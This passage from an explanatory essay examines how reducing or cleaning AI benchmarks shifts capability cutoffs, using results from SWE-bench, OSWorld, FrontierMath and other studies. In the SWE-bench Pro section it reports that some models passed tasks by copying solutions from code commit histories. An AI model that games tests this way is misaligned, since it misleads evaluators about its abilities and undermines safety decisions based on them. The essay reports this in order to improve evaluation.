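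Some AI evaluators already report bounds of this kind. In one experiment in *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a study of financial agents, 14 outcomes were unknown across 13 of the 90 tasks. The researchers analysed the 77 complete tasks, but also calculated the range of results across every possible combination of passes and failures for the unknown outcomes. They caution that these bounds are not confidence intervals. The bounds account for the missing results but not for chance variation between runs, so an evaluator needs a separate margin for that.

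The usual objection is that the bounds are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similar worst-case method for surveys in 1954 and later played it down for this reason. Model A's 45% on the medium and hard tasks, for example, is compatible with any full score from 22.5% to 72.5%, so we can't tell whether it reaches the cutoff.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible full scores. If the evaluator knows that the system would pass at least 90% of the dropped easy tasks, perhaps because every recent system has, those tasks contribute at least 45 points to the full score. A subset score of 50% or more then guarantees that the system reaches the 70% cutoff. A subset score below 40% means the system is under the cutoff, and a score from 40% up to 50% leaves the result undetermined. Model A is in this undetermined range, but its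 possible full scores now run only from 67.5% to 72.5%.

The stronger such assumptions are, the less credible the conclusion, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." The assumption fails for Model B, which passes only 88% of the easy tasks. From its 52% on the rest, the evaluator would conclude that its full score is at least 71%, when it is really 70%. The evaluator would still be right that Model B reached the cutoff. But a model that passed the same 88 easy tasks and only 50 of the others would have a full score of 69%, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had reached the cutoff too. The evaluator could check the assumption with little extra work by running the new model on some of the easy tasks.

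A rule-out doesn't require the 90% assumption, because the 40% limit already allows for a perfect score on the dropped tasks. When those tasks are easy, allowing for a perfect score makes the test only slightly stricter. A model that passes 95 of them is cleared if its full score is below 67.5%, which is 2.5 points under the original cutoff. The test becomes much stricter when the dropped tasks are hard. The evaluator then has to allow for a model passing all 40 of them, and can clear only models that pass fewer than 100 of the other 160. A model that would pass 4 of the hard tasks is therefore cleared only if its full score would be below 52%. Assuming a low pass rate on the hard tasks would relax the limit, but a new model's success on hard tasks is often what the evaluator is trying to find out.

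### When the mix imitates difficulty

These calculations work best when the groups differ in the way their labels suggest. *OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where they didn't. The benchmark has AI agents build 180 browser games and checks 10 requirements for each, such as whether enemies use a new route after the player destroys a wall. The researchers rated each of the 1,800 requirements by how complex its design was and divided them into four equal bands, from "Easy" to "Extreme". Across 11 combinations of model and scaffold, the pass rate fell from 39.5% in the Easy band to 29.3% in the Extreme band.

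This looks like an ordinary effect of difficulty, but most of it disappears when the requirements are separated by where the games came from:

| Source of the games | Share of requirements | Easy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player requests, desktop | 41.7% | 18.3% | 20.5% |
| Player requests, mobile | 41.7% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Reconstructions of commercial games | 11.1% | 56.9% | 49.7% |
| Expert designs | 5.6% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
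| All, as they fall in each band | 100% | 39.5% | 29.3% |
| All, with each source at its fixed share | 100% | 33.7% | 33.4% |

Only the reconstructed games show a clear decline from Easy to Extreme requirements. In two of the four sources, agents did slightly better on the Extreme requirements. The overall decline occurs mainly because the Easy band contains more requirements from sources on which agents do well. When Li and colleagues gave each source the same share in both bands, the difference shrank from 10.28 points to 0.33.

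If an evaluator kept only the Extreme requirements, scores would fall mostly because the mix of games had changed. An evaluator who thought the remaining set demanded more ability might lower the cutoff by the same 10 points after a different reduction, such as replacing Easy requirements with Extreme ones among the desktop player requests. The pass rate there would hardly change, so a model would reach the lowered cutoff before it had the ability the cutoff was meant to indicate.

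OCTAVE's difficulty ratings describe how complex a requirement looks on paper, and they correlate only weakly with how often agents meet it (rank correlation -0.12), so its results don't show that difficulty is generally unimportant. Groups based on earlier systems' pass rates would probably separate easy from hard work better. The scoring also compresses the differences between difficulty bands, because a game that is missing or doesn't run scores zero on all 10 requirements, which happened in 19.9% of cases. Before using difficulty groups to adjust a cutoff, an evaluator should compare the groups' pass rates within each source or type of task, as Li and colleagues did.

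## Choosing which tasks to keep

An evaluator can limit these distortions by choosing carefully which tasks to keep. Ndzomga's experiment, the most detailed on this choice for AI agents, covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

Ndzomga's preferred method is the mid-range filter, which keeps tasks with pass rates of 30 to 70%. We learn little about which agents are better from a task that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails. Under the Rasch model from item response theory, one attempt at a task gives p(1 - p) of information about an agent's ability, where p is the agent's chance of passing. This peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to half of that at about 15% and 85%. He chose a narrower band because he wanted to drop about half of the tasks. The filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks. It failed on the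 eighth, the scientific coding test SciCode, because only 4 of its 65 tasks fell within the band.

### Rankings and scores for new agents

Ndzomga chose tasks using some agents' results, then tested the selection on held-out agents to imitate the arrival of new ones. He measured how well the selected tasks reproduced the agents' ranking and predicted their full scores. For the score predictions he used R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score.

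| Agents held out | Best rank correlation | Best R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, among agents with the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One at a time, among all agents | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Each new arrival, using only earlier agents | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The rankings stayed accurate in every test, but the score predictions became much worse. If full scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an R-squared of 0.90 leaves a typical error of about 5 points, and 0.54 leaves about 10. The lowest figure may exaggerate the problem, because one benchmark has only 13 agents, and a fifth of them is two or three. But holding out a scaffold still leaves a typical error of about 9 points. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, R-squared for new scaffolds fell below zero while the rank correlation stayed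 above 0.90. The table uses the best selection method for each benchmark, so an evaluator who has to pick a method in advance should expect somewhat worse results.

Ndzomga recommends reporting rankings rather than scores from a reduced benchmark. He argues that absolute scores are misleading even on a full benchmark, because the tasks are whatever its creators could conveniently collect and the score reflects both the model's ability and the quality of its scaffold. He also cites an audit that found that seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let agents pass without the intended ability or gave credit for wrong results. Such flaws don't change the ranking if they inflate every agent's score in the same way.

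A cutoff still needs an absolute score. If five models score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60%, all of them are below a 70% cutoff. If they score 60, 66, 72, 78 and 84% instead, their ranking is the same but three of them are above it. The flaws Ndzomga describes are good reasons to set a cutoff cautiously. But the people who chose 70% could allow for the flaws they knew about in the full benchmark, whereas they could not allow for a later change of tasks.

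A ranking can still help when a reference model with a known full score lies just below the cutoff, since a new model that ranks below it is probably under the cutoff too. This inference is weaker when the two models have similar scores, because such pairs are the easiest to misorder. When Ndzomga held out a scaffold, about one pair of agents in ten was ranked in the wrong order. For an ability that no model has reached, every reference model may be far below the cutoff, so a new model that outranks them all could be on either side of it.

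### Tasks that look harder than they are

A filter that uses past results selects partly on luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 200 tasks. The evaluator runs each task four times and keeps those the model passed at most once, hoping to get a hard subset. The chance of no passes in four attempts is 1/16 and the chance of exactly one is 4/16, so the evaluator keeps about 62 tasks. On average, the model passed four of every five kept tasks once and never passed the fifth, which is 4 passes in 20 attempts. Its pass rate on the kept tasks therefore appears to be 20%, but it scores about 50% when it attempts them again.

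Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It matters for a cutoff if the evaluator uses the same runs to choose the tasks and to find the new cutoff. A model at the old cutoff appears to score 20% on the hard subset, so the evaluator sets the new cutoff there, and much weaker models reach it. Keeping the tasks that the model passed at least three times has the opposite effect. The model appears to score 80% on them, and models well above the old cutoff would fall below a new cutoff of 80% and be cleared, which is the more dangerous error for a rule-out.

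The example is extreme because real tasks differ in difficulty, and some agents produce nearly the same results every time. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer. The agent fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. It failed an average of 6.4 tasks per run and would pass only about 6% of those in another run. Luck plays a larger part on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports both successes and failures for about a third of agent-task pairs.

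The remedy is to choose the tasks with one set of runs and measure the reference models' scores with another. Ndzomga similarly left the tested agent's results out of the task selection. Running each task more often before filtering also helps, but it costs some of the money the reduction was supposed to save.

### Tasks chosen through particular models

Fresh runs don't remove a filter's dependence on the models behind it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, measured this on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models answered incorrectly. To see how the filter treats a newcomer, they repeated the selection with six models and tested the seventh on the result. They report this for six of the models:

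| Held-out model | All 2,665 questions | Questions chosen by the other six | Average of the other six on those questions | Final set, with this model among the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 54.7% | 74.6% |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 56.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 57.2% | 54.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 57.1% | 51.8% |
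| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 46.9% |

The Mistral model scored 20.7 points above the average of the models that chose the questions, while the others were within about 5 points of that average. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the Mistral model's ability, and their figures support this over the possibility that the questions were hard only for the models used in the filter. The Mistral model was already well ahead on all 2,665 questions, and it still scored 74.6% when it took part in the selection.

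Comparing the second and last columns of scores isolates the effect of including a model in the filter. When a model is added, the set gains the questions that only that model got wrong, which numbered 17 for the Mistral model and 191 for the Llama model. Since a model fails all the questions it adds, inclusion lowered the Mistral model's score by 0.8 points and the Llama model's by 6. A cutoff recalibrated on the filtering models will therefore be slightly too low for models outside the filter. The effect is much larger when the filter uses fewer models. If it keeps only the tasks that one model failed, that model's recorded score is 0% however capable it is, while an equally capable model with different weaknesses would pass some of them.

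Huang and colleagues fixed their list of seven models on August 24, 2026, when those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. By October 14, the public leaderboard had 108 models, of which 29 were in that range and 22 were above it, with the best at 91.6%. The questions still separated strong models from weak ones, but it was no longer true that leading models score about 55%.

A fixed cutoff on fixed questions would have kept its meaning during those weeks. Repeating the filter with newer models while keeping the same percentage cutoff is dangerous. Filtering with stronger models leaves harder tasks in the set, so a 50% cutoff requires more ability after every update. Models could then improve for years without reaching it, and the evaluator would keep ruling out the capability. Ndzomga recommends choosing tasks again when the rank correlation with the full benchmark falls below 0.75. Evaluators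 have to recalibrate their cutoff each time they do this.

More elaborate selection methods can also fit the reference models too closely. Aggarwal and colleagues let a coding agent try 34 ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld2, a harder successor to OSWorld, and predicting full scores from them. The agent saw the prediction errors on six models and reduced them from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results it never saw, the error went from 3.90 points to 4.00. Ndzomga found a similar weakness in a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the task that most improves its predictions. On Online Mind2Web, its average rank correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.92 for the mid-range filter. An evaluator should therefore judge a selection method only by its errors on models that had no part in the selection.

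### Sampling error

A random sample avoids dependence on particular models, but it may contain too many easy or hard tasks by chance. A system may also have a lucky or unlucky run on the tasks it gets. The two kinds of variation need different remedies, and the formula for the variance of a random sample's pass rate keeps them apart:

variance = (B / n) × (N - n) / (N - 1) + R / (n × r)

N is the number of tasks on the full benchmark, n is the number kept, and r is the number of runs. B is the variance across tasks of p, the system's true pass rate on a task. It is large when the system almost always passes some tasks and almost never passes others. R is the average of p(1 - p) over the tasks, which measures how unpredictable single attempts are. The standard error is the square root of the variance of the sample's pass rate. It is the typical distance between that pass rate and the system's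 long-run pass rate on all N tasks.

To apply this to the running example, give the 100 easy tasks a Rasch difficulty of -2, the 60 medium ones 0 and the 40 hard ones 2. A model with an ability of 0.61 then passes 93% of the easy tasks, 65% of the medium and 20% of the hard, which averages to exactly the 70% cutoff. For this model B is 0.078 and R is 0.132, which gives these standard errors in percentage points:

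| Tasks kept | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

With 20 tasks, a model whose true pass rate is 70% could easily score 60% or 80% in a single run. Repeating the runs removes only the second term of the formula, so the error never falls below the value in the last column. Adding tasks also takes fewer attempts than repeating runs. Running 100 tasks once is about as precise as running 50 tasks five times, which takes 250 attempts, so an evaluator with a fixed budget should usually add tasks before adding runs.

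Repeated runs on the same tasks can create false confidence, because the spread of their scores reflects very little of the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Across the five runs of GPT-6 Astra, the average score on the 50 OSWorld tasks was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If those tasks had been a random sample of the 295 in the version of OSWorld that Aggarwal and colleagues used, the choice of tasks alone would have added a standard error of about 4 points.

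Evaluators usually draw one sample of tasks and use it for every system. *HoloCosm* (2026), a study of ways to shrink benchmarks, finds that random samples can be accurate on average but differ substantially from one another. In each of his tests, Ndzomga drew 100 random samples of 20 tasks from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation with all 50 tasks was 0.98 for the best sample and 0.70 for the worst. If a developer's sample is too hard, every model tested on it will look weaker than it is, and the error won't average out over successive releases. The evaluator can catch this beforehand by comparing the reference models' scores on the sample with their scores on the full benchmark.

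### Informative tasks at the cutoff

Random sampling also uses much of the budget on tasks whose results are easy to predict. A mid-range filter is meant to avoid this, but it keeps tasks that the reference models pass about 50% of the time. To decide whether a system has reached a cutoff, the evaluator needs tasks that a model at the cutoff would pass about 50% of the time.

These can be entirely different tasks. Suppose that all the reference models in the running example have an ability of -1.3:

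| Tasks | Pass rate of the reference models | Pass rate of a model at the cutoff | Information per attempt at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 67% | 93% | 0.06 |
| 60 medium | 21% | 65% | 0.23 |
| 40 hard | 4% | 20% | 0.16 |

The mid-range filter keeps only the easy tasks, which are the least informative for this decision. Together, the 100 easy tasks provide no more information about a model at the cutoff than the 40 hard tasks, while the 60 medium tasks provide more than twice as much. If the evaluator also forgets to recalibrate, a model can reach the cutoff by passing only 70% of the easy tasks, although under the Rasch model it would score just 43% on the full benchmark.

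Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, describe the same problem for language models in general. They keep a question if at least one of nine reference models passes it in 20 to 80% of repeated attempts. If a new model is much stronger or weaker than all nine, there are few remaining questions that it passes about half the time, so its ability is hard to estimate. They solve this by generating new questions that each such model should pass about half the time. For a cutoff decision, though, the tasks only need to be informative near the cutoff, because even a rough measurement shows which side a model is on if it is far above or below.

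The choice of reference models matters for the same reason. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests BestRand, a method that builds its selection on random subsets and matches them using a few reference models. Choosing these models from the low end of the score range gave significantly worse results than spreading them evenly across it. *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks* (2026) also does not assume that every previously tested system is relevant to the current decision. For a cutoff, the most relevant reference models are those that score close to it on the full benchmark.

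Often there are no reference models near the cutoff, because nobody has yet built a model with the ability in question. The evaluator must then use weaker models to estimate how a model at the cutoff would do, and assume that the Rasch curve holds well beyond the data. If no reference model has ever passed a task, the Rasch model can't give it a finite difficulty. The evaluator can instead estimate the difficulty from how long the task takes a human, but should check that estimate against results as soon as stronger models become available.

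### Comparing the designs

Asgari and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing tasks for agents, none of which uses past results, with random sampling among them. They also included a version of the mid-range filter that takes the tasks whose past pass rates are closest to 50%. For each agent, they used the plain pass rate on a fifth of the tasks as an estimate of the full score. Their errors therefore show how misleading the score would be if someone compared it with an unchanged cutoff. These are the median errors, in percentage points, on six of their ten benchmarks:

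| Benchmark | Full pass rate of a typical agent | Random | Mid-range | By category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 3.3 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27% | 3.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 23% | 9.3 | 31.1 | 4.4 |
| USACO | 39% | 4.2 | 12.3 | 13.8 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 40% | 10.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| GAIA | 49% | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The mid-range filter pulls scores towards 50%. On SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the typical agent's pass rate from 73% to about 60%, so agents would reach an unchanged capability threshold too late. On SWE-Bench Pro, it raised the pass rate from 27% to about 48%, so agents would reach the threshold too early. The filter did well on GAIA, a test for general assistants, because the typical score there was already close to 50%.

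Ndzomga got better results with the same kind of filter. Averaged over his tests, it predicted full scores better than the other methods he compared (R-squared 0.67). Keeping only the hardest tasks predicted them very poorly (-3.36). But he first fitted a conversion from the selected tasks to the full score, which Asgari and colleagues did not do. A mid-range set can therefore be used to estimate the full score if there are enough reference models to fit the conversion, but its raw pass rate should never be compared with the old cutoff.

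The "by category" method sorts tasks by features such as the software project, the presence of an error message and the length of the text, then takes one task from each category in turn. It had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, but was much worse than random sampling on USACO, a set of programming contest problems. The method gives small categories too much weight. It divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories, 30 of which contain a single task. Those 30 tasks make up 6% of the benchmark but 30% of a 100-task selection. The comparison may also make the method look better than it is, because the figures for random sampling average over 100 draws, while the by-category estimates for all agents came from a single selection, and a lucky selection would have improved all of them.

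Choosing hard tasks is useful for finding failures to study, but it distorts the estimate of the full score. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate several aspects of the difficulty of each task in SWE-bench Verified, then looked up agents' published results on the 100 tasks rated hardest. The typical agent had failed 53 of them, compared with 27 in a random sample. The estimate of the full score from the hard tasks was off by 25.8 points. They also cost about $80 to run, compared with $45 for the random ones.

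Aggarwal and colleagues compared four methods of choosing 32 of their 295 OSWorld tasks, using the chosen tasks to predict the score of a held-out agent. Random sampling was off by 5.95 points on average and sampling across difficulty levels by 5.08. A method based on item response theory did worst, at 8.08 points, probably because eight agents are too few to fit it. The most accurate method, at 4.42 points, selects a small set of tasks on which the agents' pattern of successes and failures resembles the pattern on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, its error on partial-credit scores was 2.16 points, but with 49 or 51 it was more than 4. The 2.16 figure is therefore too unstable to rely on, and 4 points is a safer estimate of the error with 50 tasks.

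These experiments didn't test tasks selected for a particular cutoff, but the next table uses the running example to compare designs. It assumes a budget of 60 tasks, each run once, and a model exactly at the 70% cutoff. The standard errors are in points of the full score. For the two designs that keep only one difficulty group, the standard errors also assume the Rasch model correctly converts the result into a full score.

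| Design | Tasks | Raw pass rate at the cutoff | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 from all 200 | 70% | 5.6 |
| Stratified | 30 easy, 18 medium, 12 hard | 70% | 4.7 |
| Mid-range for the weak reference models | 60 easy | 93% | 6.8 |
| Chosen for the cutoff | 60 medium | 65% | 3.6 |
| Hard set plus a random sample of the rest | 40 hard, 20 others | 41% | 6.9 |

Choosing tasks for the cutoff looks best, but its advantage depends on how well the Rasch model fits. Models A and B both score exactly 70% on the full benchmark but pass 60% of the medium tasks instead of the predicted 65%. The Rasch conversion would give them an estimated full-benchmark score of about 67% and wrongly clear both. This 3-point error would cancel most of the gain over a stratified sample. Choosing tasks this way makes sense when the cutoff marks a level of ability, several reference models lie near it,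 and the evaluator expects to check many systems against it.

A stratified sample is the better choice for a single check on the 200 tasks. The cutoff stays at 70%, and the evaluator doesn't need reference models close to it. If the difficulty labels are poor, the sample is still about as good as a random one. A purely random sample is reasonable when there are no labels, preferably with 100 tasks or more. If results from a few reference models exist, the evaluator can use them to guard against an unrepresentative sample. BestRand compared most favorably with learned methods when it had only a few reference models, and it remained competitive with hundreds or thousands.

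The hard set with a random sample of the rest is the least precise design for the total score, because it uses two thirds of the budget on a fifth of the benchmark. An evaluator might still prefer it if the hard tasks have their own cutoff, since it includes all of them. The 20 other tasks let the evaluator estimate the score on the rest of the benchmark, which a hard-only filter would leave unknown. The evaluator can't compare the raw 41% with the 70% cutoff until they restore the original weights of 20% for the hard tasks and 80% for the rest.

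## Removing faulty, leaked or unrunnable tasks

Whichever of these designs an evaluator uses, some of the chosen tasks may be broken. Removing them also moves the cutoff, even though a broken task is poor evidence of ability. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and 10 of the 100 reject every correct answer. The model failed those 10, so it passed 60 of the 90 valid tasks, or 66.7%. If the 10 tasks instead accept any answer, the model passed only 50 of the 90 valid tasks, or 55.6%.

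Both kinds of fault occur in SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench with longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from 100 randomly chosen tasks that its author audited with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In one task, the code must let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the new feature. In another, a test passes only if the code returns "false" when checking that 3 is not among the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, so correct code fails.

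### Whether the cutoff allowed for the faults

Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks in the running example reject every correct answer. The cutoff after removing them depends on how the evaluators chose the original 70%. If they chose it because a worrying reference model scored 70% on the full benchmark, the faulty tasks had already lowered that score. The model passed 140 of the 180 valid tasks, so the new cutoff is 77.8%.

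But the evaluators may have chosen 70% because they expected a system able to replace a research engineer to solve that share of such work. That reasoning assumes working tasks, so the cutoff on the 180 valid tasks stays at 70%, or 126 passes. A model with 126 passes scored 63% on the old benchmark, and the evaluators cleared it. In this case, removing the invalid tasks shows that clearing the model was a mistake, and raising the cutoff to 77.8% would preserve that mistake. If nobody recorded the reasoning, 70% is the safer choice for ruling out the capability.

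### Auditing only the failures

Audits often start with the tasks that models fail, because expert reviewers are expensive and failures look suspicious. An audit confined to one model's failures can only raise that model's score, because each removal reduces the total number of tasks but not the number of passes. If a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers remove 10 of its 40 failures, its score rises to 60 out of 90, or 66.7%. If 15 of the tasks it passed had also accepted wrong answers, a full audit would remove those too, leaving 45 passes out of 75 and returning the score to 60%.

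OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit with this weakness. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the 500) that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details, such as a specific function name, that the task description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

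Both main kinds of fault cause tasks to reject correct work. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, so it could not say how many of them accept incorrect work. Filtering for difficulty can also concentrate faulty tasks, since a "hard" subset made of the 138 audited tasks would have consisted mostly of faulty ones.

Removing the 82 tasks would leave 418. If the 82 were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on the full benchmark, and the best score at the time, 80.9%, would become 96.8% on the remaining tasks. However, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If a model scored 80.9% on the full benchmark and 31 of the tasks it passed were among the 82, its score on the rest would be 89.4%.

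Later scores exceeded the supposed ceiling. *SWE-bench*, an online summary of results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 93.9% on the 500 tasks. Even if it passed every other task, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones on average. Either many of the 82 were less broken than the reviewers thought, or the model had learned from its training data what the tests required.

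An example from GPT-5.2 shows how the second explanation can work. The tests for one task in the web framework Django require a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Faults and leaks therefore interact, because an overly strict test blocks models that have only the task description to work from, but not those that have memorized the original fix.

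### SWE-bench Pro's broken tasks and high scores

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. Software agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment on each, finding 200 broken. A parallel review with five engineers per task found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

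Yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected correct work, scores could not have gone much above 70%. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so the model passed at least 56 tasks on the shorter list of broken tasks, or at least 105 on the longer one.

Lenient tests explain some of those passes. They were the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. But a model that passed all 69 would still have passed at least 36 other tasks that the engineers considered broken. Copied answers may account for some of these. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the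 records of past changes to the code.

The 80.3% does not determine the model's score on the valid tasks. With the 249 tasks removed, the model could have passed anywhere from 338 to all 482 of the rest (70.1% to 100%). With the 200 removed, the range is 72.9% to 100%. The model would reach a 70% cutoff on either list but might miss a 75% cutoff, and only the results for each task could show whether it did.

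Both of OpenAI's detailed reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks. The LessWrong audit covered fewer tasks but chose them at random, so it could find faults that no filter had flagged. It calls lenient tests the most common problem, but later says the same of task descriptions that demand details the tests never check. Both problems let a system pass without doing all the work, so an audit of failures would tend to miss them.

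### Corrected problems in FrontierMath

Owners can also repair faulty tasks, which makes old and new scores harder to compare. FrontierMath is a set of expert-written mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar while "scores are higher across the board".

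GPT-5.5 has scores on both versions of Tier 4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 35.4% on the old version, which matches solving 17 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. On the corrected version, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75%. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports 72.5%, with a margin of 7.1 points.

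Removing seven failed problems would have raised the score only to 17 out of 41, or 41.5%. If GPT-5.5 had failed the other 12 faulty problems before they were corrected and solved them all afterward, its score would have been 29 out of 41, or 70.7%. Even that maximum is slightly below the reported scores, so chance or different test settings probably contributed too.

A developer with a 50% rule-out cutoff on Tier 4 would have cleared GPT-5.5 on the old version but not on the new one. The developer can't calculate the new score from the old one, because corrected problems are new tasks that the model has to attempt. The old results can give at most a range for the new score.

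How much needs rerunning depends on the fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes repairs to two problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the models' saved solutions. The other had an error in the problem itself, so Epoch AI reran it for every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Models at or below 10% kept their old results, which could make their scores about two points too low. Skipping those reruns is sensible when the capability threshold is far above 10%.

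### Leaked tasks

OpenAI looked for leaked tasks in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the original fix and tried different prompts to draw out memorized details. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This shows that the models were trained on those tasks, but not which of their passes depended on that training.

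Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview checks the submitted code itself for signs of memorisation. As *SWE-bench* summarises it, a Claude-based auditor gives each solution a probability of memorisation from 0 to 1. The auditor looks for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removes a task for all models if any model's solution exceeds a chosen probability, and plots the pass rates as the filter becomes stricter.

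At a probability threshold of 0.7, the filter removes 8 to 15% of the tasks, depending on the version of SWE-bench. This shrinks Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The unfiltered lead on SWE-bench Verified is 13.1 points (93.9% against 80.8%). Anthropic therefore concludes that memorisation is not the main reason for the improvement.

The filter also makes the benchmark easier for the older model. Claude Mythos Preview's pass rate stays roughly the same at every setting, while the comparison models do better when the filter is stricter, so the removed tasks must have been harder than average for them. For example, if the filter removed 50 of the 500 tasks, Claude Mythos Preview stayed at 93.9%, and the lead shrank by the full 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed only about half of the removed tasks. A cutoff left at the same percentage would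 be easier to reach for models that hadn't memorised anything.

Removing leaked tasks also assumes that the model would have solved them at the same rate as the remaining tasks. Suppose a model passes 140 of the 200 tasks, and 20 of its passes look memorised. Without those 20 tasks it scores 120 out of 180, or 66.7%, which is below the 70% cutoff. But its true score could be anywhere from 60%, if it could have solved none of the 20 without remembering them, to 70%, if it could have solved them all. To rule out a capability, the evaluator should count the suspect passes as real unless the model can attempt equivalent tasks that it hasn't seen.

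Evaluators can close some leaks without removing tasks. Epoch AI deletes any project history dated after the issue and cuts off network access, so an agent can't look up the human solution during the test. This doesn't help if the model memorised the solution in training.

### Tasks that would not run

Technical exclusions are usually small, but they differ between developers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. A model that scores 75% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from about 71.5% to 76% on the full set.

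The effect is probably much smaller than these bounds. Leaving out the 16 tasks that Epoch AI excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. For 11 of the 16 tasks, at least one system on that leaderboard had found a solution, so not all 16 are unusually hard. Epoch AI calculates a worst-case change of 3.2 points, for a model that fails all 16 and passes every other task. An evaluator can ignore a fixed exclusion of this size unless the score is within a few points of the cutoff.

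Counting a task as failed because the equipment failed is more dangerous for a rule-out. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the old FrontierMath Tier 4, 8 of the 48 problems had connection errors, and such problems generally counted as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the errors, so a reader can work out that the score might have been as high as 9 out of 48, or 18.8%. An evaluator should rerun such tasks, or report the upper bound if it can't.

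### Automated fault-finding

Item response theory can point reviewers to questions with wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, extend the Rasch curve with a slope, a floor and a ceiling for each question:

P(pass) = floor + (ceiling - floor) / (1 + exp(-slope × (ability - difficulty)))

Land and Bikel model each question with a curve that gives the chance of a model producing the official answer, depending on its ability. The curve's floor allows for lucky guesses, and its ceiling is the chance for an arbitrarily strong model. They fit the curve twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0. With a ceiling of 0, the curve falls as ability rises. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong.

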